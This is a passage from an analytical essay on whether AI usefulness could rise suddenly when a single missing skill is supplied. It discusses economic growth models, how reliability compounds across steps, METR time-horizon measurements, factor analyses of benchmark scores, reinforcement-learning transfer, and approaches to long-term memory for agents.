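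The exact figures are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary, and they estimated how fast machines had taken over tasks by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". For private business, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people is 3.6 points a year, but it falls to 0.1 if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported.

They simulate a future economy in which automation produces more ideas, and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes *explosive*, meaning that it speeds up until output in the equations becomes infinite on a particular date. That date doesn't come until around 2060, and only if machines take over the last weak links. If people must always do 5% of the tasks,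 such as rewiring old buildings or running a kindergarten, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. If he is right, an AI that is superb at software and mediocre at everything else could add little to output and still help someone hack a bank.

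### How fast the remaining tasks go

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, predicts a faster timetable. It reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. The post instead predicts at least 30%, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, make a more formal case for rapid growth. New ideas in any field get harder to find, which slows research down. Two feedback loops speed it up. Better technology in one research sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, explosive growth arrives within six years if AI takes over all software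 research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, likewise contrast this result with the work of Jones and Tonetti.

Both sides, including Jones and Tonetti, predict explosive growth if machines end up doing everything. They differ in how quickly they assume machines will take over the tasks that still hold output back. Suppose that machines do their own tasks without limit, that people move to whatever tasks are left, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Then each time the share of tasks needing people halves, output rises by a factor of about 2.7. If the share halves every twenty years, that adds about 5% a year to output, and if it halves every two years, about 64%. The tasks are equally strong complements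 in both cases, so we can't use evidence of bottlenecks today to predict whether growth will be slow or fast.

A related difference concerns research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of goods as everything else, so a task that holds back the economy also holds back new ideas. Davidson and colleagues allow software research to become fully automated while most other work has barely changed. Their result is therefore only as plausible as the assumption that no essential part of software research, such as choosing what to work on, will still need people.

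*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the pace of automation as depending on data. Doing a task produces data about it, which makes machines better at it, so machines take over more of the work. When tasks are complements, machines in the model eventually do almost everything, because an economy that is short of some task does more of it, which generates the data for automating it.

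But if the stock of capital is fixed, the end of the process is slow, because the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. For example, if the share were proportional to one over the number of years since the start, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. People keep these last tasks even though machines can do them, because people are still cheaper. If the economy can also build up its capital, however, Farboodi and colleagues find that growth explodes in finite time, no matter how strongly the tasks complement one another.

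Farboodi and colleagues also find that markets put too little capital into tasks for which data are scarce, at least at first, because firms ignore the value of their data to others. AI Impacts expects people to see a valuable threshold coming and work towards it early, but this underinvestment is one reason they might not do enough. AI also produces no data from tasks it cannot do at all, so developers have to pay people to create the data, as several companies now do with lawyers and doctors. Farboodi and colleagues think this problem might be only temporary.

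Even full automation of research might not bring about a technological singularity immediately. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory can double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one. Dividing research among many workers would still be difficult when the workers are machines, and this could be the remaining bottleneck.

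### Many tasks waiting for one skill

None of these growth models predicts a jump in output when AI acquires a single skill. Explosive growth would transform an economy, but it is closer to a steep, continuous rise than to a discontinuity. In the models of Jones and Tonetti and of Farboodi and colleagues, this is partly because tasks are ordered by how well they suit machines and neighbouring tasks differ only slightly, so machines take over a few at a time. Neither model has a large group of different tasks that all require the same missing skill.

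According to the missing-piece argument, such a group exists. If an inability to learn on the job is what keeps AI from working as a bookkeeper, a paralegal or a travel agent, one advance could make it suitable for all three jobs at once. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already did 81% of the tasks in American private business in 2023. If a single skill let them do half of the remaining tasks, the arithmetic above implies that output would eventually rise by a factor of 2.7. This is an upper limit because it assumes unlimited machines and workers who can do any task.

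The rise would also take time, because firms would not all respond together. Demirer and colleagues show that when firms differ in how they use the same AI, their separate rigid processes can add up to an economy-wide CES formula. Each firm may reorganise abruptly, either when the skill appears or a year later when it redesigns its workflow, while total output rises fairly smoothly.

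## Can steady improvement in several skills look like a sudden gain?

Usefulness can also rise late and steeply when no skill is missing. Suppose a letter has to be right in ten respects, such as the customer, the price and the tone, and the office assistant is equally good at all ten. If it gets each one right 50% of the time, independently, only 0.1% of its letters are entirely right. As with Kremer's ten tasks, that share is 35% if it gets each one right 90% of the time, and 60% at 95%. If all ten skills started at 50% and improved by 5 percentage points a year, the share of entirely correct letters would rise from 0.1% to 3% over the first four years, and from 35% to 60% in the ninth year alone.

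In the ninth year, a user who saw only the finished letters might well conclude that the developers had found a missing ingredient. That year's gain of 25 percentage points is only about 1.6 times the eighth year's gain, but it would have taken 37 years at the average rate of the first four years.

Plotting the same figures as ratios removes most of the apparent suddenness. The share of good letters grows 2.6-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the ninth, so proportional growth is slowing. But the 9.5-fold rise from repairing one very weak skill in a single release would stand out on either kind of chart.

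### Image models that learn to combine

For a controlled demonstration in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on 5,000 simple pictures, each showing a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. They left out some combinations, including small blue triangles, which differed in at least two respects from every training picture.

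After about four passes through the pictures, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it still used red, the more common colour, for almost everything. Around the twentieth pass, it began to use blue in combinations that were one change away from the training pictures. Small blue triangles appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth pass. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. This score rose sharply, while an additive score for the same pictures rose smoothly.

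The researchers suggested that the sudden abilities people had noticed in large AI models might partly come from this kind of multiplication. But the three skills in their experiment did not improve together. Colour lagged until the final stage of training and limited overall performance, so the result looks at least as much like a missing piece as like the product of several steadily improving skills.

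The same ambiguity runs through the simple mathematical model in the paper. A learner has a fixed chance $p$ of picking up each of $n$ skills at every time step, and never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If $p$ is 5%, the learner has an even chance of having one given skill after 14 steps, ten skills after 53 and a hundred skills after 97. Larger combinations take longer to learn, but the time grows slowly with their size. The curve is smooth because it shows a probability. Any particular learner gains the combined ability when it learns its last skill, and an observer would see that skill as a missing piece.

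In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to combine skills without a long delay. They assumed that understanding a passage of text takes a random handful of skills, and that a model's mistakes track its excess loss, which is the part of its word-prediction error that a better model could avoid. On published scaling trends, making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. Joining two passages doubles both the skills needed and the mistakes made. So the larger model should do as well on pairs of skills as the smaller one did on single skills, and another tenfold increase should achieve the same on groups of four.

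These are lower bounds, so the real gains could be larger. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale. However, their theorem describes an idealised kind of text and depends heavily on the assumption that text mixes skills at random.

### Good parts, poor wholes

Later experiments suggest that combining skills can be much harder than multiplying their success rates implies. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) reports one in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the parts of a chess task. The model learned to turn a compact one-line description of a position into a drawn board, to reason about the drawn board, and to turn a board back into the one-line form. When asked to do all three in sequence, it got almost nothing exactly right, while a model trained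 on the whole task got 91% right. If the first model had succeeded at each part even 80% of the time, multiplying those rates would have predicted success on about half of the full tasks.

The three skills were evidently not enough. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies a likely missing ability, recognising that a task combines several skills and matching each skill to the right step. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why practice on separate skills transfers poorly to tasks that combine them. Partway through a long task, a model has to choose what to do next based on its own intermediate results, and exercises on single skills may include few such situations.

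The ability to combine skills could therefore be another factor in the product, and it could be near zero even when all the others are near one. This supports the missing-piece argument, because tests of separate skills wouldn't reveal the gap. But training on the whole chess task was enough to close the gap, at least for that task.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses the product of single-skill accuracies as a baseline for pairs of skills, which can show whether two skills interfere with each other. If accuracy on a pair is well below the baseline, improving either skill separately might not fix the problem.

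### Fifty steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to one skill that a system has to use many times. If an AI system makes no corrections and its errors are independent, it completes a fifty-step task 0.5% of the time at 90% reliability per step, 8% of the time at 95%, and 61% of the time at 99%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task can be. With reliability $p$ per step, the number of steps a system can complete with success rate $s$ is about

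$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps if it gets each step right 90% of the time, 14 steps at 95% and 69 at 99%. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length to 138 steps. At any high level of reliability, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, even though a test of single steps would show smaller and smaller gains. That apparent slowdown is the illusion in the paper's title. If developers halved the error rate at regular intervals, task length would grow exponentially at a steady rate, with no jump.

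Sinha and colleagues then measured how far real models depart from the formula. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of those that answered directly, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, it would have been only about 95% accurate per turn, so it must have become less accurate as it went on.

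To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the record was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the record. The largest models stayed accurate when the record was long and correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums usually continues with more of them.

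Models that write out their reasoning before answering, known as thinking models, mostly avoided this. Qwen3's thinking versions were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the record contained. Thinking also let models do many more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do only a few, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, could do over 100. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 could do 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540. Both would then be at least 99.8% accurate on a single addition, so an ordinary test of single additions would barely distinguish them.

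Thinking partly fits both accounts. It was a single addition with a large effect, like a missing piece, but it worked by making every step somewhat more reliable. If a model that completed six-step tasks 80% of the time can now complete hundred-step tasks at the same rate, its reliability per step has risen from about 96% to 99.8%.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers is very different from office work. Their measure also counts a run as a failure after one mistake, whereas people and AI systems doing real work can often correct their mistakes.

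### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, has data on more realistic tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of most tasks by timing skilled people doing them. It then fits a curve for each AI system showing how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

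In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report that the 50% horizon of the best systems has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. That sounds like several skills improving together. The newest systems are hard to place on the trend because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

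Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the curves might be explained by an AI system having a constant chance of failing for every minute of work that a person would need. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, and the 80% horizon would always be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that METR later re-estimated them at about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36.

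Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, did not fit a constant error rate. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's statement that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, or 0.09 times its 50% horizon. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half.

Some of the mismatch may be noise. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and at the bottom of that range the ratio would be an unremarkable 0.25. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Even so, Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the rate falls as a task proceeds. Hamilton's typical curve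 for AI systems implies a ratio of about 0.15. Hamilton's curve for Opus 4.5 had much the same shape as the others, which puzzled Ord.

### Hard tasks or an absent skill

The ratio can be low even if the failure rate is constant within every task, as long as some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose a system has a half-life of 30 minutes on 45% of tasks and 30 hours on the rest. Its 80% horizon over the whole collection is about 25 minutes, because the hard tasks quickly lower the average success rate, while its 50% horizon is over four hours. The ratio is 0.10, close to that of Opus 4.5.

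An absent skill can produce the same number. Suppose instead that 16% of tasks, short and long alike, require something the system cannot do at all, and that it has a constant failure rate on the others. Its success rate never exceeds 84%, so it falls to 80% on quite short tasks, and the ratio comes out at 0.09. (Both sets of figures are illustrations, not estimates for Opus 4.5.)

Zhao (2026) proves a more general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, cannot show that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have produced the same curve. Moss (2026) finds in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that allowing for differences in difficulty changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

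Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR normally runs each system six times on every task. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every attempt at tasks that take people around two hours, it would succeed every time or fail every time on only about 3% of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it actually succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. So its failures mostly come from something about particular tasks, rather than from random slips.

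A model may fail at longer tasks because it lacks one skill or because the tasks are harder in many ways at once. One commenter on the Opus 4.5 results noted that the model succeeded on about a quarter of tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. Another pointed out that the shorter group was mostly cybersecurity tasks. This suggests weakness in cybersecurity more than a limit on task length, although the number of tasks is small.

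The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A fairly small improvement could therefore take a system from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. This would look like a leap on a chart of horizons, though neither a missing piece nor the multiplied effect of several skills would have caused it.

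### Observations that would separate the two accounts

The most direct test is to supply one skill artificially and see how much output improves. If ten skills are all at 0.9, making one perfect raises output only from 35% to 39%, whereas perfecting a single weak skill at 0.1 raises it tenfold. The running-total experiment was a test of this kind, since the researchers provided the plan and the knowledge. The models still failed on long runs, so planning cannot have been the only thing holding them back.

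Changes in the two horizons between releases can also provide evidence of whether developers supplied a missing skill. If developers halve a system's failure rate on every task, its 50% and 80% horizons both double. In the example with an absent skill, supplying that skill would more than quadruple the 80% horizon but lengthen the 50% horizon by only a third. From OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon rose while the 80% horizon fell from 32 minutes to 27. One would not expect this if Anthropic had just filled a gap that affected tasks of every length.

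Results on individual tasks would distinguish the two explanations better than either horizon. If the new system has gained a missing skill, it should nearly always complete a group of tasks that the old system never completed, and those tasks should all require that skill. Under steady improvement, success rates should rise gradually across many kinds of task, including those where the old system sometimes succeeded.

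Neither comparison shows whether errors build up within a task. To test this, Zhao suggests giving systems the same task at several lengths, with repeated attempts at each, and sometimes inserting an error to see whether the system recovers. METR's existing runs provide only weak evidence of such a buildup. In the older data, Zhao's estimates for the five strongest models are consistent with a failure rate that rises during a task, if several untestable assumptions hold. In the newer data, this result disappears for all of the ten strongest models when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing.

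## Do AI systems have separate skills that could be missing?

Every formula for combining skills starts with a list of skills, each with its own quality. AI developers train one large network, mostly on text, instead of building a system from such a list, and people later describe parts of the network's behaviour as "planning" or "memory". If nothing these words describe could be missing while the rest is present, there is no missing piece to add.

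Two skills can be separate in at least three ways. They are *statistically separate* if systems that are good at one are no more likely than other systems to be good at the second. They are *separately trainable* if developers can improve or remove one without much effect on the other. They are *mechanically separate* if different parts of the network perform them. Skills can be separate in one of these ways but not another. For example, a car's brakes and engine are different mechanisms, and a garage can replace either one alone, but their quality is correlated across cars because expensive cars tend to have good versions of both.

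According to the missing-piece argument, developers will add one skill to a system that already has the others. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether skills can be trained separately, but most of the data are about whether scores vary together.

### Scores that rise together

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Applied to AI, the simplest version treats model $i$'s score on test $j$ as

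$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the score after putting all tests on a common scale, $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and $e_{ij}$ is everything particular to the test. The correlation between two tests should then be the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If one general factor cannot reproduce the correlations, researchers add more factors. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models and gives its share of the total variance. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.7, the first component's share is 73%. For people, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share at 40% to 60%.

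In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. They interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the basic ability to predict text). The factors were only moderately correlated. For example, GPT-NeoX had the highest language modelling score of any model but was below average on the other two factors. With so few models, though, the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly.

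A year later, the evidence for one general ability looked stronger. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance among 77 models, and the first three about 97%. Simple tests and the results of much weaker models were also enough to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, even though this might seem like a separate skill.

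Newer analyses also find one dominant dimension, but they differ on how much of the variance it explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer reports 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the dimension explains only about half.

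Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, borderline significant component beyond general capability. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that this reflects Anthropic's choice to concentrate on agentic coding.

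*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) could separate these influences better because it covered over 4,000 openly available models. Its preferred description has one general factor and a smaller factor for each of six benchmarks. General ability rose reliably with model size. The instruction-following factor did not, but it was much higher in models that developers had tuned to follow instructions. Those models also scored lower on a factor for "soft" reasoning, though that estimate was less reliable. Instruction following looks like a skill that developers can train separately, though this seems to weaken another skill. But the study compared different models, not the same models before and after tuning.

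The number of factors may not match the number of separate skills. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that studies disagree on the number because they don't meet the preconditions of factor analysis, including a set of tests broad enough to cover most of the relevant abilities. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyzed 5,055 models and found factors that largely corresponded to the benchmarks the questions came from. Those benchmarks might measure separate skills, or each might just have its own style of question.

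The correlations between benchmarks are probably also too high because they compare older models with newer ones, and a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Similarly, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own finding that the median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73.

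Even a correlation among models of the same age could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs all the tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the contingent world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

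### A skill that no model has

None of these studies could have found a skill that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test of remembering yesterday's corrections, the scores have no variance, so their correlation with scores on other tests is undefined and the test drops out of the analysis. Tests on which every model gets nearly full marks drop out for the same reason, as Krakauer notes.

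A shared weakness can also remain hidden in tests that models partly pass. Suppose the score on every test is a model's general ability multiplied by the quality of its memory, and memory quality is 0.1 in all models. The scores would then be perfectly correlated, and one factor would explain 100% of the variance. But raising memory quality to 0.95 would multiply every score by 9.5. So a large general factor is not evidence against a missing piece.

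These methods also don't show whether skills are complements. The usual models add the contributions of the factors, which assumes that a strong skill can make up for a weak one.

The general factor might shrink when the first few models acquire a skill that the others lack, because the models would then differ in a new way. Krakauer reports a similar drop on four benchmarks, where the first component's share of the variance was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released after September 2024, when thinking models began to appear. But the later group has only four models, which can yield at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests were unrelated. Krakauer says that the data are not enough to confirm a second factor.

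To find a skill that all models lack, researchers need to compare models with something that has it, such as people. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. A good player doesn't reopen boxes already ruled out. On the harder picture version, eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 without a record of their moves, while several AI models scored close to zero even though they could see every move they had made.

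A model that reopened used boxes had the record in front of it, so the mistake doesn't necessarily show that it lacked memory. Automatic notes on the state of the game made no significant difference on average in the versions where the researchers tried them. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to hold information in mind, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. That may be right, but GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures, which could equally mean that it had trouble reading the pictures. On text alone, the best models did as well as people or better.

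The results show how hard it is to identify a missing skill from a model's performance alone. They also show that we can tell little from a correlation about how good models are at a skill. Across ten models, average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks, yet some of the models were far worse than people at finding tokens in pictures.

### Skills as chunks

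One theory of how networks learn makes skills separate by definition. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or *quanta*, that a network either has or lacks. It also proposes that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first.

They wanted to explain how particular abilities could appear suddenly while overall error falls smoothly. Number the chunks from the most used to the least, and suppose that the frequency with which the training text calls for chunk $k$ is proportional to $1/k^{\alpha+1}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If each missing chunk costs the same whenever the text calls for it, then a network that has learned the first $n$ chunks has an excess loss of about

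$$L(n) \propto \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha n^{\alpha}}$$

For example, when $\alpha$ is 1, learning twice as many chunks halves the excess loss. Each new chunk adds a whole skill but changes the total loss only slightly. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this pattern on artificial datasets. They also used an automatic method to sort language models' behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that how often the skills were used roughly fitted the theory.

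If the theory is right, it gives one reason why one skill might lag far behind the rest. Remembering what a customer said last Tuesday rarely helps predict the next word of a web page, so this skill could be very far down the list. Developers could move it up by adding training tasks that often require it. Models might then learn it quickly, much as the missing-piece argument requires.

But later work questions whether networks learn chunks one at a time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many chunks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills, but reports that the original theory predicts the effect of network size well and usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. If networks learn skills in parallel, a rare skill could still come late, but weak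 versions of it would appear first.

### What training on one task does for others

Reinforcement learning is a more direct way to test whether skills can be trained separately. A model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Researchers can train a model in one domain and then measure how much it improves in others.

In 2025, whether training in one domain improved performance in another seemed to depend on how similar the domains were. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found large gains in the domain used for training and some transfer between mathematics and code, but little transfer to less structured domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when trained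 on directly. The paper explains that models' original training text already includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that practice in other subjects helps bring out that knowledge. If so, a skill that a model lacks entirely is the least likely to improve along with the others.

Several experiments in 2026 found wider transfer. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that training small models on mathematics maintained or slightly improved their general reasoning and coding. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer-support environment. The model's score rose by 11.4 percentage points on new tasks of the same kind, and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests, one of them also set in retail.

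Transfer still weakens as tasks become less alike. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared five environments and found that agents generalised well to new tasks in their training environment, but less dependably to other environments. Training in several environments helped. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports average gains of 0.56 on new problems from the training families and 0.63 on new but related families. The gains were only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems that required different kinds of decision or limited the agent's chances to experiment. In simulations of running an online shop for a year, the trained agent's average result was 3.4 times the original model's.

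Of these results, *Rufus-Air* (2026) comes closest to showing a single broad skill improving. After training on about 2,000 general tasks that involved using software tools, its model scored 7.8 and 9.8 points higher on two outside tests of tool use, while its scores in mathematics, science, coding and following instructions stayed the same or rose modestly. Tool use therefore seems at least partly separate from those other skills. It is less clear whether tool use is one skill. *Rufus-Air* describes what the model learned as a habit of planning several steps, calling tools correctly, reading the results and recovering from errors. These might count as four skills, but the training improved them together, and the test scores don't show how much each contributed.

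Researchers can look for evidence of mechanical separation by disabling part of a network and seeing which abilities suffer. *FAC²E* (2024), which proposes separate tests for language and for thinking, cites earlier work that identified core regions for language and "knowledge neurons" that store facts independently of the language used. These findings suggest that networks are partly divided by function, but the functions are broader than the skills usually proposed as the missing piece. Even if disabling one region destroyed only planning, developers might not be able to add planning to a network trained without it, because the other parts of the first network were trained to work with that region.

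### Parts or labels

On one view, memory and planning are parts that developers could add to a system. This is easier to argue for memory, because developers could give the forgetful office assistant a store of corrections without changing the network that writes its letters. For planning, the best argument is that training on some skills does little to improve others, so an otherwise excellent model could be very weak at a skill its developers neglected.

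Alternatively, these skills may be human labels for overlapping kinds of behaviour that mostly improve together as models improve. A person who can't plan a holiday probably can't plan a party either, so we speak of one skill, but an AI system's failures may not group in the same way. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner attributes the *jaggedness* of AI, meaning the large unevenness of its abilities compared with a person's, to features of the tasks, without referring to missing parts. Success is easy to verify in some tasks and hard in others, some involve adversaries who want the system to fail, and some require physical presence.

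Toner's other explanation is that some jobs depend on information that is hard to give a model. One of her colleagues manages grants at a university, which means using several awkward websites, knowing which guidance is out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. An AI that fails at this job might appear to lack planning or memory when it actually lacks information that nobody has written down. Toner suspects that a system built to do the job at one university would not be much use elsewhere.

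If the labels view is entirely right, the missing-piece argument is weak, because no skill would stay far behind the others for long, and developers could not add planning without also improving much else. Usefulness might still rise steeply if many small improvements multiplied or if general ability itself jumped. A jump in general ability would be more like finding the secret sauce than adding a last missing skill.

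But the missing-piece argument is also weaker if skills are entirely separate. Epoch AI points out that in the contingent world, developers have to work for every improvement on every benchmark. A system would then probably have many gaps, and after developers filled one, the next-weakest skill would still limit it. If learning to plan customer refunds did nothing for planning an audit, then "planning" would be hundreds of small skills that developers had to supply one job at a time.

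For one advance to make AI suitable for many jobs at once, the missing skill has to be separate from the other skills but shared across jobs. Training on everything else must fail to produce it, and it must be useful to bookkeepers, paralegals and travel agents alike. The tool-use training in *Rufus-Air* roughly fit this pattern, since it helped much more on outside tests of tool use than in mathematics or science. But the gains were less than ten points, and the model could already use tools to some extent. An advance that made AI suitable for many jobs at once would have to be much larger and spread at least as widely.

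## Is long-term memory a missing piece?

Among the usual candidates for the missing piece, long-term memory is perhaps the most likely to be both separate from other skills and useful in many jobs.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how AI systems might learn after training, points out that language models already remember a great deal in two ways. They have knowledge from training, and they have a *context window*, the text a model can attend to at one time. Developers measure its size in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports a one-million-token window for a model Anthropic released in November 2026.

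When a session ends, the window empties and the network is the same as before. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones, and get by with diaries and whiteboards. *Persistent memory* is information from earlier sessions that a system keeps and can use later. In current products it works much like the diary. It sits outside the network, and something has to put the right page back in the window. (Changing the network itself would be closer to learning on the job.)

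### Four ways to remember a reason

Suppose an AI agent maintains a firm's software for a month. On day 2 it makes a reporting program read customer records in batches of 64, because larger reads freeze the firm's old database server. On day 19 the firm replaces the server, and the agent raises the batch size to 500. On day 28 a colleague asks it to tidy up the odd-looking batching code. The code doesn't show why the program reads records this way, so the agent has to remember the reason.

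The simplest method is a longer context window that holds everything the agent has read and written. While it all fits, nothing is lost, and the events of days 2 and 19 stay in the right order. But a month of work doesn't fit. In one collection of agents' work on websites, the record of one task averages about a quarter of a million tokens, so a million-token window would hold about four tasks. The model also has to notice one old remark about a server among many logs.

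With retrieval, software keeps the old text in a store, searches it when a question comes up, and puts the closest matches in the window. The store can hold the whole month, but the model receives only what the search returns. If the conversation on day 2 was about a frozen server and never mentioned batches, the search may miss it. Or it may return both the old batch size and the new one, with nothing to show which is current.

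An agent can also write notes for itself, and many coding agents load a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. But the agent loses whatever it didn't think was worth writing down. On day 2 it might well record the batch size and leave out the server, because the reason for the batch size was obvious at the time. Notes also go out of date, and they don't help if the agent doesn't read them.

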